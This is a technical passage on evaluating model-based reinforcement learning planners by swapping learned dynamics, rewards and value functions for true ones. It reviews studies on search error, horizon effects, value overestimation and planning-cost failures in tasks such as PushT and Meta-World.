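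Both planners should face the same starting states and use the same random seeds. This removes only some of the noise from the comparison. As Pandya notes, once the agents choose different actions, they reach different states, and the same random numbers then apply to different situations. Chen's method avoids this problem for a single decision by replaying a shared history and changing that decision.

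The replanning schedule affects how much a swap can improve performance. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) points out that in a deterministic simulator with no disturbances, replanning can correct only errors in the model and limits of the search. A planner with the true dynamics has no model errors, so frequent replanning gives the learned planner extra help and probably makes the learned dynamics look better. If one planner replans every five steps and the other every 25, the comparison changes both the dynamics and the replanning schedule.

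A swap also requires choosing search settings, and there may be no neutral choice. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tuned their planner with the true dynamics and kept those settings for all the learned ones. This makes the comparison consistent but may favour the true dynamics, because a planner can use a longer horizon with a perfect simulator than with a learned network. Settings tuned on the learned dynamics could favour those instead. Testing several search budgets and horizons shows whether the conclusion depends on the settings.

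A true reward can also make the search harder. If it only indicates whether a plan succeeds and all 300 plans fail, CEM has no basis for choosing the best 30. The planner may then do badly even though the reward and dynamics are correct. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* uses the true number of steps to the goal, which still ranks plans that fall short.

### Swapping after training or retraining

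An experimenter can put the true component into a trained agent or train a new agent with it from the start. Pandya and You et al. both swap after training and leave the networks unchanged. Their approach shows what went wrong in the existing agent's decisions, while retraining shows how good an agent could have been if its designers had been able to use the true component during training.

Giving a trained agent the true reward can produce a different result from training it with that reward, because agents often learn from their own experience. Lutter and colleagues note that an agent gathers most of its data where its reward is high, so its learned dynamics become specialised for those places and its reward can't be swapped freely. For example, a robot's learned reward might wrongly keep it away from the left half of a table. If an experimenter gives the trained robot the true reward,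 it may plan to go left, where it has collected almost no data, and fail. The swap then seems to show that the reward wasn't the problem, but a robot trained with the true reward would have explored the left half and learned how things move there.

Pandya raised one planner's coverage from 43.8% to 78.4% just by adding simulated runs with altered actions to the training data, keeping the number of training updates and the search the same. A retrained agent might also improve because its data changed, and its "learned dynamics" would then be a different network from the original agent's. To prevent this, Lutter and colleagues trained all their dynamics models on one fixed set of 500 episodes, recorded from a separate agent at several stages of its training. Fixed data make the cells comparable, but they also remove the effect of the reward on what the agent learns.

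### Value functions and the ends of episodes

If a planner uses a value function, replacing the reward network may leave most of the score unchanged. Suppose an agent can earn one point per step forever, with γ = 0.99 and a planning horizon of five steps. The five predicted rewards contribute 4.9 to the score and the value function contributes 95.1. Even with the true reward at each imagined step, 95% of the score would still come from the value function, a network trained on the old reward.

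An experimenter can remove the value function from every cell, as Lutter and colleagues do, but then the planner needs a horizon long enough to include the consequences that matter. The experimenter can also replace the learned value function with a true value. For example, *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* adds the number of steps the agent would still need, at full speed, after the end of each imagined future. Keeping the learned value function is also acceptable if the cell is labeled as using it.

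The rules for ending an episode can contain errors in the same way. Suppose a game gives one point per step, and a ten-step plan kills the player at the third step. If the learned dynamics don't predict the end of the game, the planner will count ten points instead of three, even with the true reward at every step.

In LeWorldModel-style planners, a real episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, but the planning cost depends only on the last predicted state. A plan that reaches the goal at step 15 but has left it by step 25 would succeed, yet it gets a poor score. You et al. run every simulated candidate to its full length, even past the goal, so that this flaw is the same with true and learned dynamics. Stopping the simulator at the goal would have improved the scoring as well as the dynamics.

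### Rerunning the search or rescoring its candidates

So far, a swap has meant running the whole search again with the new component. It takes less computation to record the candidates the original planner considered and score those again. *Search or Scoring?* recorded 900 of the 9,000 candidates for each of 64 PushT tasks and ran them all in the simulator. *PhyLatent* (2026) similarly compares each plan's predicted cost with the cost of its real outcome for three failures in a cube-moving task.

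These methods can give different results. In the invented example below, higher scores are better, and an experimenter swaps in the true dynamics while keeping the learned reward. The original search never tried plan C because every plan near it scored low under the learned dynamics.

| Plan | True value | Score with learned dynamics | Score with true dynamics | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
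| B | 8 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 2 | 12 | No |

The agent as built chooses plan A and earns a reward of 5. If the recorded plans are rescored with the true dynamics, the agent chooses B and earns 8, so the swap appears to gain 3. But if the agent searches again with the true dynamics, it chooses C, because the learned reward badly overrates C's real outcome, an error that the learned dynamics had masked. The agent then earns 1, so the swap appears to lose 4.

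Rescoring can also gain less than rerunning the search. If C were truly worth 12, rerunning the search would gain 7, but rescoring would miss most of that because the best plan isn't on the list. In *Search or Scoring?*, the planner's lowest-cost recorded candidate fully succeeded on 44 of the 64 tasks, and picking a successful candidate wherever one existed would have raised this only to 47.

Rescoring is the right way to test whether a component ranked the recorded plans correctly. It holds the candidates fixed, so only the new scores can change the choice. But the result depends on which candidates the experimenter records. CEM's last round contains mostly similar plans that the learned components already scored highly, which is a reason to sample early rounds too, as *Search or Scoring?* did. Only rerunning the search can show how the agent would perform with the new component, because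 it lets the planner find new errors.

Zhou and colleagues found a related difference when they repaired the contact glitches. On the container tasks, one control model's corrected success rate was 87.3% when they replayed the recorded actions of the affected episodes and 87.1% when they let the model act afresh. For another model, the rates were 91.0% and 78.4%. They applied the repair briefly in the replays but throughout the new episodes, so the choice of actions may not explain the whole gap.

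### Without a simulator

A real robot can't return to exactly the same state, and trying every candidate would take too long anyway. At five seconds per attempt, including the reset, 9,000 candidates would take 12.5 hours for a single decision. Pandya says that branching from saved states "is not a hardware collection procedure".

A robot can still run the two of the four cells that use learned dynamics. Planning in these cells needs only predictions, so both are possible if the true reward can be computed from those predictions. The experimenter then judges what the robot actually did. The two cells with true dynamics require a simulator of the robot in place of the real world, which introduces its own errors.

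The experimenter can also run a few chosen plans several times each, in random order, from starting positions that are as similar as possible. Differences between the starts then become noise that averages out. If this noise gives each plan's score a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true scores of two plans differ by 0.2, each plan needs 18 runs before the difference between them is twice its standard error. In a deterministic simulator with an exact reset, one run of each would be enough.

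Recorded data allow a weaker test. Alrasheed and colleagues used 2,958 recorded episodes from a real robot arm to check whether their models ranked the recorded actions above random alternatives. The models did so reliably only for targets up to five recorded steps ahead, and some not even that far. But nobody knows what the alternatives would have led to, so a model that preferred one of them may occasionally have been right. An experimenter can also apply the learned reward to both the predicted outcome and the real one, though only for the recorded action. A large gap between the two scores reveals a prediction error that matters to the planner.

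## Can planning fail when both the dynamics and the reward are true?

A planner with the simulator's dynamics and the task's own reward can still fail because it tries only some of the possible plans and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It may also rely on a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that, and those estimates can be wrong. The planner works the same way in all four combinations of true and learned components, so the combination with both true is the control for the other three. Errors in the learned dynamics or reward can't have caused any failures that remain there.

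Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states. One of its A actions moves it a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end for good. Only the last state pays a reward. The planner draws m random sequences of n actions and has perfect dynamics and a perfect value function. A random sequence avoids the dead end with probability 1/Aⁿ, so the chance that at least one of the m sequences avoids it is

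1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this is 63% for a horizon of three steps and one in ten million for a horizon of ten. The planner collapses as its horizon grows, although nothing it uses is wrong. (Looking one step ahead would be enough here, since the true value function already shows which action leads to the dead end.)

A bigger search budget can only help this planner. More generally, if a planner draws plans at random and scores each by its whole true outcome, extra plans can't make its choice worse on average. But most planners score only the first few steps, so more search can hurt them. In an invented example, a robot looks five steps ahead and has no value function. One random plan in 100 picks up a coin worth 1 point and leaves the robot stuck in a pit. The other plans earn nothing in those five steps, but they keep the robot out of the pit, and it later earns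 5 points on average.

| Plans tried | Chance of finding the coin | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

The planner correctly predicts the outcomes and rewards of the first five steps, but it ignores all later rewards. Adding the true value of the state at the fifth step would prevent the collapse.

### A target beyond the horizon

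Alrasheed and colleagues found that a planner with perfect dynamics can fail because its horizon is too short. They tested sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a door. Their planner used the simulator to look five steps ahead, and CEM ran three rounds of 100 candidates before each step. Each plan was scored by the smallest true distance it reached from a target state. The targets came from an expert's run of the same episode and moved ahead as the robot made progress.

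The robot succeeded in 92% of episodes with targets five steps ahead, but in only 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. Every episode that succeeded with the farther target also succeeded with the nearer one, as did 165 episodes that had failed.

With the far targets, a planner with learned dynamics succeeded 40% of the time over sixteen tasks, nearly the same as the simulator planner. The two planners also used different scores, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prediction errors. On eight of the harder tasks, again with targets twenty steps ahead, the learned planner succeeded 16.9% of the time and the simulator planner only 3.8%. The difference in scores therefore probably matters. Over all sixteen tasks, prediction errors may have hurt the learned planner about as much as its score helped it.

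On those eight tasks, extending the horizon from five steps to twenty raised the simulator planner's success from 3.8% to 46.3%, even with a quarter as many candidates to keep the number of simulated steps the same. Using the full number of candidates raised success to 55.0%, a gain that came from more search alone. Each step consists of two actions with four numbers each, so a twenty-step plan has 160 numbers to choose, and even the larger search tried only 300 plans per decision.

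### Is distance the true reward?

Distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress when the agent has to take a detour. A robot may first have to move further from the target to get its gripper into position to grasp an object. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* gives a more extreme example, where an agent can cross thin ice or walk around it. An agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal can never reach it, but still gets a better distance score than one partway along the safe route.

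But detours may not be the main problem in the robot-arm tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the distance to the target fell almost steadily during the expert's demonstrations. They also found that five-step plans become hard to tell apart when the target is out of range, because none of them gets close to it. In one test with learned dynamics, the best random candidate scored 40% better than average for targets five steps ahead, but only 3% better for targets twenty steps ahead. In a drawer-closing task, the five-step planner ranked the expert's actions below about 75 of 100 random alternatives. With a twenty-step horizon, it ranked them above all 100.

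The simulator computes this distance exactly, but the distance is only a proxy for Meta-World's test of success, which is whether the robot has done the task. The experiment therefore shows that planning can fail even with true dynamics and a perfectly measured proxy. The real success rule would hardly have helped, because the expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish a task, and every five-step plan would score zero for most of an episode. The planner needed a measure of how much work remained after its fifth step.

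The simulator-based planner in *Contingency Planning* used the true time to the goal as its measure, with extra penalties for falling and for running out of time. In one task, two doors lead to the goal, one of them is locked at random, and visiting a switch off the direct route reveals which one. A planner that could choose only a fixed sequence of actions never sent the agent to the switch and succeeded in 59% of 200 episodes. A planner whose plans could branch depending on what the agent observed visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes and succeeded in 87%.

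This is a clear case of planning failing with true dynamics and a true reward. A planner limited to fixed action sequences can't use what the switch reveals, so it treats visiting the switch as lost time. On the thin-ice task, where a fall comes without warning, branching made no difference and both planners succeeded every time. Scoring plans by squared distance was less reliable, even with the same simulator. The branching planner still did well with the doors (87.5%), but it fell through the ice in 17% of episodes.

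### How much failure comes from search?

*IMWM* attributes the failures that remained after its swap to search. *Search or Scoring?* describes how machine translation researchers separate search errors from model errors by scoring a known solution. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead compared two ways of searching. For each of three published planning systems (DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs), they kept the networks, planning cost and search budget fixed and changed only how CEM draws its samples.

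The dynamics networks in these systems read actions in blocks of five, but the published planners draw the five actions independently, so the actions tend to cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. In the PushT training data, where neighbouring actions are similar, the block averages have a standard deviation of 0.89. Only 4.7% of the published planner's initial draws have a block average at least 0.89 from zero, so it seldom tries a strong, sustained push. Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times, which raises that share to 37%.

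They ran both versions on 1,188 episodes of PushT and two navigation tasks. Failures fell from 135 to 61.

To turn this into a bound, let F(P) be the failure rate of planner P with a given model and cost. Consider every planner that uses only that model, its cost and the same budget, and let F_min be the lowest failure rate any of them could achieve. Yin and colleagues call F_min the model error. The rest of the published planner's failure rate is its search error. Nobody knows F_min, but it can't be higher than the failure rate of the new planner. If P₀ is the published planner and P₁ the new one, then

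search error = F(P₀) − F_min ≥ F(P₀) − F(P₁)

As a share of the published planner's failures, the lower bound is (135 − 61)/135, or 55%.

Both failure rates are estimates from a limited number of episodes. F(P₀) is 0.1136 and F(P₁) is 0.0513, a difference of 0.0623. Its standard error is

√[F(P₀)(1 − F(P₀))/1,188 + F(P₁)(1 − F(P₁))/1,188] = 0.0112

Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.0438, or just over 38% of F(P₀). This calculation ignores that both planners faced the same tasks, and accounting for that raises the limit to about 42%. The estimated share is 74% for the two navigation tasks and 34% for PushT.

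The bound doesn't separate the remaining failures into dynamics and reward failures, because "model error" covers the predictor, the planning cost and the budget together. "Search error" is also broad, since it includes cases where the planner found a bad plan that the model scored too highly, as long as another planner with the same model would have avoided it. These are still scoring failures caused by the planner exploiting the model's errors, even though a different search can prevent them.

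Another of their experiments, which also tried repeated actions but with a planner called NG, shows how this can happen. NG carries out the single best-scored candidate, whereas CEM uses an average of several good ones. Repeating actions cut NG's successes on PushT from 52 to 34 out of 96. In a sample of 24 tasks, its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states they actually led to had a median cost of 0.535. More than a third of the planned movements were outside the range of the training data. If this had been the published planner, switching back to independent actions would have cut its failures from 62 to 44, so at least 29% of the 62 failures would have counted as search failures under the formula. But the immediate cause was that the dynamics wrongly predicted where those plans would lead.

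A similar explanation may account for part of the main result. For CEM on the same 24 tasks, repeating actions lowered the median predicted cost only from 0.089 to 0.075, while the median cost of the real outcome fell from 0.147 to 0.081. So the new search may have helped partly by finding plans that score better and partly by choosing plans that the dynamics predict more accurately. The published CEM planner stayed within the range of the training data, so any such errors were less extreme than NG's.

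Yin and colleagues used learned components throughout, so their result doesn't test the case where both the dynamics and the reward are true. It does show that search can matter more than the choice of dynamics network. The new sampling removed 18 failures each from DINO-WM and DDP-WM, which differ mainly in their dynamics networks. The two systems were only 8 failures apart with either kind of search.

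The initial spread of the sampled actions matters too. When Yin and colleagues kept the repeated actions in DDP-WM but started the search with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1, failures rose from 18 to 44, more than the published planner's 36. An experimenter who tests the true dynamics and reward with only one sampling setting could therefore mistake a badly tuned search for a limit of planning.

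### Values that nobody corrects

A learned value function can also make an agent fail even when it has the true dynamics and reward. The best-known example, from 2024, involves agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent trains a dynamics network on the recordings, uses it to simulate short runs from recorded states, and trains a policy and a value function on those runs. Designers kept the runs short to stop prediction errors from building up, and penalised the agent for going where the dynamics network was uncertain.

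*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) replaced the learned predictions of states and rewards with the simulator's and trained the agents again, and many got much worse. With medium-quality recordings as training data, the score of a simulated two-legged walker fell from 87.7 to 7.2 and that of a one-legged hopper from 106.6 to 17.2, where 100 is roughly expert performance. A third robot, the half-cheetah, hardly changed (74.6 to 72.2), so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too broad.

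The trouble comes from how these agents learn values. After each imagined step from state s to state s′, the agent updates its estimate like this:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

Q is the value function, which estimates the value of taking an action in a state, r is the reward, and π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state, s′. The estimate for s therefore depends on the estimate for s′. If every run lasts five steps, the agent may be able to reach some states on the fifth step but no sooner. It never acts from those states, so it never corrects its value estimates for them, but it still uses those estimates to update the values of other states. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

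Because the policy is trained to maximize estimated value, it learns to head for whichever of these states the value function overestimates most. The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 on the fifth step adds about 96 to the estimate four steps earlier.

Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane, again with the true dynamics and reward. When they trained the agent on imagined runs of 10 steps instead of full 30-step episodes, the values grew without limit and the final policy ignored the reward. When they supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

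The learned dynamics had worked better because of the uncertainty penalty. Dynamics networks tend to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are also more common, so the penalty happened to keep agents away from those states. The simulator has no uncertainty, so the swap reduced the penalty to zero and removed this safeguard along with the prediction errors. Sims and colleagues replaced the penalty with another safeguard, using the lowest of several value estimates. With the true dynamics and some retuning, the walker then scored 101.2 and the hopper 101.6.

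Later work suggests that the short runs were an important part of the problem. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) replaced the value estimates in one learning method with the results of long imagined runs and found that training became much more reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) explains why longer runs help. After H imagined steps, the learned value is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512.

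Their agent routinely simulates runs of 64 to 512 steps, stops when the dynamics become too uncertain, and uses no uncertainty penalty. Over 33 datasets, it did about as well as the leading methods that avoid unfamiliar actions, while versions with short runs failed because they overestimated values. But long runs also accumulate prediction errors when the dynamics are learned, as *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) points out.

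Chang and colleagues found a related problem in agents that plan while acting. They added the same search method to two agents with similarly accurate dynamics, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. It improved TD-MPC2 on most tasks in a standard set but made MR.Q worse on all of them. MR.Q's value function had learned to evaluate its policy network, but the search now chose the actions, and the value estimates became too high. On another group of tasks, adding search cut MR.Q's normalised score from 1.46 to 0.67, a drop that could have been blamed on the dynamics. Taking the lowest of ten value estimates, along with a few smaller changes, raised the score to 1.54.

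### What to subtract before blaming a component

Let J* be the best performance possible on a set of tasks. The shortfall of the agent as built has two parts:

J* − J(learned, learned, B) = [J* − J(true, true, B)] + [J(true, true, B) − J(learned, learned, B)]

The first bracket is what the planner loses even with both true components, whether through its sampling, its horizon, the form of its plans or a value function that is still learned. Only the second bracket can be divided between the dynamics and the reward. If the best possible success rate is 100%, the planner with both true components reaches 70% and the agent as built reaches 40%, then only 30 of the 60 missing points can be divided this way. Similarly, if performance collapses between two budgets, with the agent as built losing 20 points and the control with both true components losing 12, the learned components account for the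 extra 8.

The second bracket can also be negative. For the walker trained on medium-quality recordings, it is 7.2 − 87.7 = −80.5. Splitting that drop between the true dynamics and the true reward would make them look harmful, although the value function and the lost safeguard caused it.

An experimenter should therefore get the control working before comparing the other cells, by testing longer horizons, different sampling settings and, where possible, a true value function. On the eight harder robot-arm tasks, a five-step planner succeeds only 3.8% of the time with perfect dynamics, so using it as the control would leave almost no room to detect the harm done by a learned component.

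## What happens with the true reward and learned dynamics?

Most researchers who plan with learned dynamics and the true reward compare the result only with a planner that has both true components, because the reward for a simulated robot is often a short formula that nobody needs to learn. For example, in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) gave the planners the reward formula for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that should run as fast as it can. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of its action.

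### How much prediction errors cost

Wang and colleagues tested 11 model-based methods on 18 tasks. The closest comparison to a component swap in their results is between two planners that both search with CEM. One predicts outcomes with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same experience, and the other uses the simulator. They did about equally well on easy tasks. For instance, when balancing a pole on a cart, the planner with learned dynamics scored 199.5 and the one with true dynamics scored 199.9. Their scores were far apart on four robots that have to run, walk or hop.

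| Task | Learned dynamics, 200,000 steps of experience | Learned dynamics, 1 million steps | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,795 | 2,876 | 14,777 |
| Walker2D | 260 | 1,932 | 7,720 |
| Ant | 1,166 | 1,675 | 12,115 |
| Hopper | 1,125 | 288 | 3,232 |

Five times as much experience closed 22% of the gap on Walker2D, 5% on Ant and less than 1% on HalfCheetah, while the score on Hopper went down. Wang and colleagues call this the dynamics bottleneck and suggest two explanations. Errors may build up over a long prediction, especially in states the agent has never visited. The agent also gathers its own data, so bad plans may keep it away from the states it most needs to learn about. In either case, more data of the same kind wouldn't help much.

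Each score averages only four runs, and some scores vary widely between runs. The true-dynamics score on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 13,964, almost as large as the score. Wang and colleagues also tuned each planner's horizon and number of candidates separately, so the planners differ in more than their dynamics.

That may help explain an odd result from planners that draw all their candidates at random, without CEM's later rounds. With the same kind of ensemble, the learned dynamics scored higher than the true ones on HalfCheetah (967 to 816), Walker2D (313 to −1,641) and Hopper (−1,470 to −2,467). With CEM, the true dynamics were ahead by 2,107 points on Hopper, so an experimenter who had tried only random search might have concluded too quickly that the learned dynamics were better.

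The true dynamics also lost their advantage when the observations were noisy. After Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to HalfCheetah's observations, the planner with the true dynamics scored about 1,640 and the one with learned dynamics about 1,880. Presumably, the true dynamics don't help much when the planner starts its predictions from the wrong state.

### Do longer horizons hurt because of the dynamics?

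Wang and colleagues found that planning further ahead often lowered the score, and they call this the planning horizon dilemma. For HalfCheetah with learned dynamics, they published scores for every combination of eight horizons and ten search budgets, from 100 to 1,000 candidates, once with their standard observations and once with observations preprocessed as in an earlier study. The table averages each horizon's scores over the ten budgets.

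| Planning horizon (steps) | Standard observations | Preprocessed observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,515 | 1,558 |
| 20 | 1,624 | 3,857 |
| 30 | 1,881 | 3,482 |
| 40 | 1,359 | 3,457 |
| 50 | 1,252 | 2,831 |
| 60 | 1,732 | 2,905 |
| 70 | 1,644 | 2,871 |
| 80 | 1,779 | 3,116 |

With standard observations, the scores show no clear trend as the horizon grows, and individual scores are very noisy, ranging from 675 to 3,629 at a horizon of 30. With preprocessed observations, the average more than doubles between 10 and 20 steps, then drops by about a quarter by 50 steps. So there is some evidence that scores collapse at longer horizons, but only with preprocessed observations.

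There is no sign that larger search budgets hurt the planner. With standard observations, the five smaller budgets average 1,609 and the five larger ones 1,588. With preprocessed observations, the averages are 2,856 and 3,163. But a thousand candidates per round is a modest search, and a planner that tried a hundred times as many might still find plans that look much better under the learned dynamics than they are.

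Performance dropped at long horizons even with the true dynamics, so accumulating prediction errors cannot be the only cause. Wang and colleagues report that horizons of 20 to 40 steps worked best with either learned or true dynamics. They attribute this to the search, which had to cover many more possible plans at longer horizons with the same number of candidates.

The most striking results with the true dynamics come from versions of the tasks that end early when the robot enters a bad state, such as a fall. Setting the horizon to 100 steps cut the Ant score from 8,074 to 4,340 but raised Walker2D from 105 to 6,310 and Hopper from 261 to 818. A walker can take a while to fall over, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead probably misses the fall until it is too late. The best horizon therefore depends on the task even when every prediction is right. An experimenter who sees a drop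 with learned dynamics has to run the same horizons with the simulator before attributing the drop to the networks.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran part of that check. Their planner uses the known reward formula, simulates four steps ahead with learned dynamics, and adds a learned value function for everything after that. They added it to two trained agents that otherwise acted without planning. Planning helped a lot on Humanoid, a simulated human body, but less on HalfCheetah and Walker. To test whether bad predictions were responsible, they also planned with the true dynamics. This improved performance in most cases, by varying amounts, and sometimes worked better than planning with the learned dynamics. Prediction errors therefore explain some of the missing improvement, but not the cases in which planning barely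 helped even with the true dynamics.

Dong and colleagues also tried longer horizons with the learned dynamics on Humanoid. Planning somewhat further ahead raised scores slightly, but planning 16 steps ahead worked badly. They suspect that prediction errors compounded. That is plausible, but they don't report results for a 16-step planner with the true dynamics, which would test it. Each Humanoid action consists of 17 numbers, so the planner has to choose 272 numbers for a 16-step plan, compared with 68 for a four-step plan. A search that works for four steps may fail for 16 for that reason alone.

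### When learned dynamics are good enough

Learned dynamics can also be the easiest part of the agent to get right. Dong and colleagues constructed a task with two actions and a state that is a single number between 0 and 1. A graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces for each action, so a tiny network can represent the dynamics. But the best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

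With γ = 0.95, H is 20 and the best policy has about two million pieces. If the agent plans k steps ahead, it can choose the best actions using a value function with only 2^(H−k+1) pieces. Planning ten steps ahead reduces this to 2,048 pieces, because the planner works out the complicated part by simulation. In another small task, whose best policy had 765 pieces, an agent without planning stayed below the optimum even with 16,384 neurons in its value network. Planning three steps ahead with learned dynamics came close to it.

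More realistic robots can come close too, if their dynamics networks get suitable data. Lutter and colleagues trained on fixed recordings, which removes the problem of bad plans leading to bad data. They gave the planner the reward and compared several kinds of dynamics network with the simulator. Deterministic networks predict a single next state, while stochastic networks predict a probability distribution. For a simulated walker, with ensembles of each kind and a maximum score of 1,000, the averages were:

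| Task | Deterministic networks | Stochastic networks | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 898 | 690 | 968 |
| Walk | 869 | 750 | 921 |
| Run | 465 | 158 | 590 |

The deterministic networks reached 93% of the simulator's score at standing, 94% at walking and 79% at running. These gaps are much smaller than in the 2019 benchmark, but the tasks, networks and data all differ. A single figure for the loss from using learned dynamics would be misleading, because at running the planner lost either a fifth or nearly three quarters of the achievable score, depending on the type of network.

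Lutter and colleagues then kept the dynamics and changed the reward. Deterministic networks trained on recordings of walking scored 504 when the planner used them with the reward for running, slightly better than networks trained on recordings of running (465). Networks trained on recordings of standing scored only 395, presumably because those recordings contain few of the fast movements that running requires.

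### Plans that only work in the network

If the reward function is correct and the planner still predicts more reward than it receives, the dynamics must have predicted states that don't occur, so Lutter and colleagues compared predicted and actual reward. The planner rarely overestimated its future reward with the simulator but often did with learned dynamics.

The plans make the errors in the learned dynamics easy to see. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string and has to catch it in a cup. With learned dynamics, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The reward formula correctly gave a high score to a ball in the cup, but the ball could not get there through the bottom. The planner failed to control the humanoid with every type of learned dynamics, and it found actions that made the body float in mid-air.

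In the ball task, the networks predicted the collision between ball and cup for ordinary sequences of actions, but the search found a sequence for which they predicted no collision. This is exploitation in the sense used earlier, and the reward can't be the cause because the planner used the true one. A test on ordinary recordings would have missed the error.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to planning in other ways. In the same task, the planner did well only when each prediction covered 1/20 or 1/25 of a second, even though the prediction error was then about ten times as large as with steps of 1/50 of a second. Lutter and colleagues point out that the agent needs to know that the ball can't go through the cup, but not exactly where the ball goes after it bounces. They also found that training the networks to predict more steps at once kept lowering the prediction error, but beyond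 a certain number of steps it lowered the reward too.

### Two choices from the same 256 plans

A stricter test scores the same list of plans with both the learned dynamics and the simulator. Pandya did this in PushT with a known planning cost, mainly the distance between the corners of the block and the corners of its target. From each of 1,911 states, the dynamics network predicted the outcomes of 256 candidate plans, and the simulator computed the real ones. The plan with the lowest cost in the simulator is by definition the best on the list. Pandya uses "selection regret" for the extra true cost of the plan selected using the network's predictions, which measures how much prediction errors worsened the decision.

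Pandya tested networks trained only on demonstrations and networks also trained on simulated runs with altered actions. Adding those runs greatly improved control in closed-loop tests.

| | Demonstrations only | With altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and true rankings | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Share of the 32 best plans that the network also ranked in its top 32 | 40% | 65% |
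| Extra true cost of the chosen plan | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| True cost of the chosen plan minus its predicted cost | 5.93 | 2.27 |

The costs are roughly in pixels. On unseen demonstrations, the two kinds of network predicted the outcomes of recorded actions about equally well, with normalised errors of 0.011 and 0.012. With random actions, the first kind had more than three times the block error of the second, and its average prediction of the block's position was slightly worse than a guess based on doing nothing. A planner considers many actions that no demonstrator would have chosen, so only the random-action test resembles planning.

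Even the better networks overestimated progress. During real episodes, the chosen plans were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made 1.2. When Pandya replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator throughout the planner, coverage rose by 13.1 percentage points and the success rate by 45.3. The success rate rose much more partly because success requires the block to cover more than 95% of the target, so a small improvement in the final position can turn many near misses into successes.

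The gain also depended on where the search started. The figures above are for a planner that starts each search from a fresh proposal by its policy network. A planner that started from its own previous plan reached 51.1% coverage with learned dynamics and 49.4% with the simulator, though the two runs used different starting scenes. The true dynamics seem not to have helped this planner. As with random search on Hopper, an experimenter using it would have missed a fault in the learned dynamics that a better search would have exposed.

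### What these comparisons can't show

None of these studies can detect a fault in a learned reward, because the planners didn't use one. In each comparison, both planners score predicted outcomes with the same formula. If the formula gives high scores to the wrong outcomes, both planners will pursue them, and the difference between the planners will still measure only the effect of the dynamics. The studies also can't measure how the dynamics and the reward interact, because they test the learned and true dynamics only with the true reward.

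Pandya's results show that a dynamics swap would be easy to overinterpret. The planning cost includes a small penalty for distance from the block, so a network can lower its regret by ranking approaches to the block better, without getting better at predicting how to push it. In one example, the learned dynamics and the simulator gave different plans from the list, but neither plan moved the block, and the simulator's plan only brought the agent closer to it.

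In a separate door-opening task, Pandya used a reward formula based on the distances from the door handle to its goal and from the hand to the handle. Better training data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, but a policy that imitated an expert succeeded 98.6% of the time. The planner's remaining failures may come from its learned dynamics, from looking only five steps ahead, or from a formula that doesn't reward the right movements. Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones would test only the first explanation. Testing the formula requires changing it while keeping the dynamics fixed.

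### A better planning cost with the same dynamics

Singh did this in the TwoRoom task. With the usual cost, the planner reaches most nearby goals but few distant ones. To see whether prediction errors could explain these failures, Singh first measured the predictor's accuracy on recorded movements. At 25 steps ahead, the planner's horizon, its error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. At 75 steps ahead, it was only 19%.

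The planning cost did much worse. Singh compared the distance between pairs of embeddings with the real distance between the positions they represent. The embeddings were 15.9 apart on average for positions less than 20 units apart. This average rose to 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, then levelled off, and was 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. A planner that starts far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance from the cost, and it can sometimes lower the cost by moving away.

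The failures fit that explanation. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended further from the goal than they had started. The success rate was 100% for goals less than 60 units away, 37% for goals 60 to 100 units away, and 6% for goals 100 to 140 units away.

Singh tested two replacement cost functions, the distance between decoded positions and a learned step count, without changing the encoder or the predictor. With weights from an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, decoded distance raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88%, and the step count raised it to 98%. With the weights that the original authors released, success rose from 14% to 70% and 34%, respectively.

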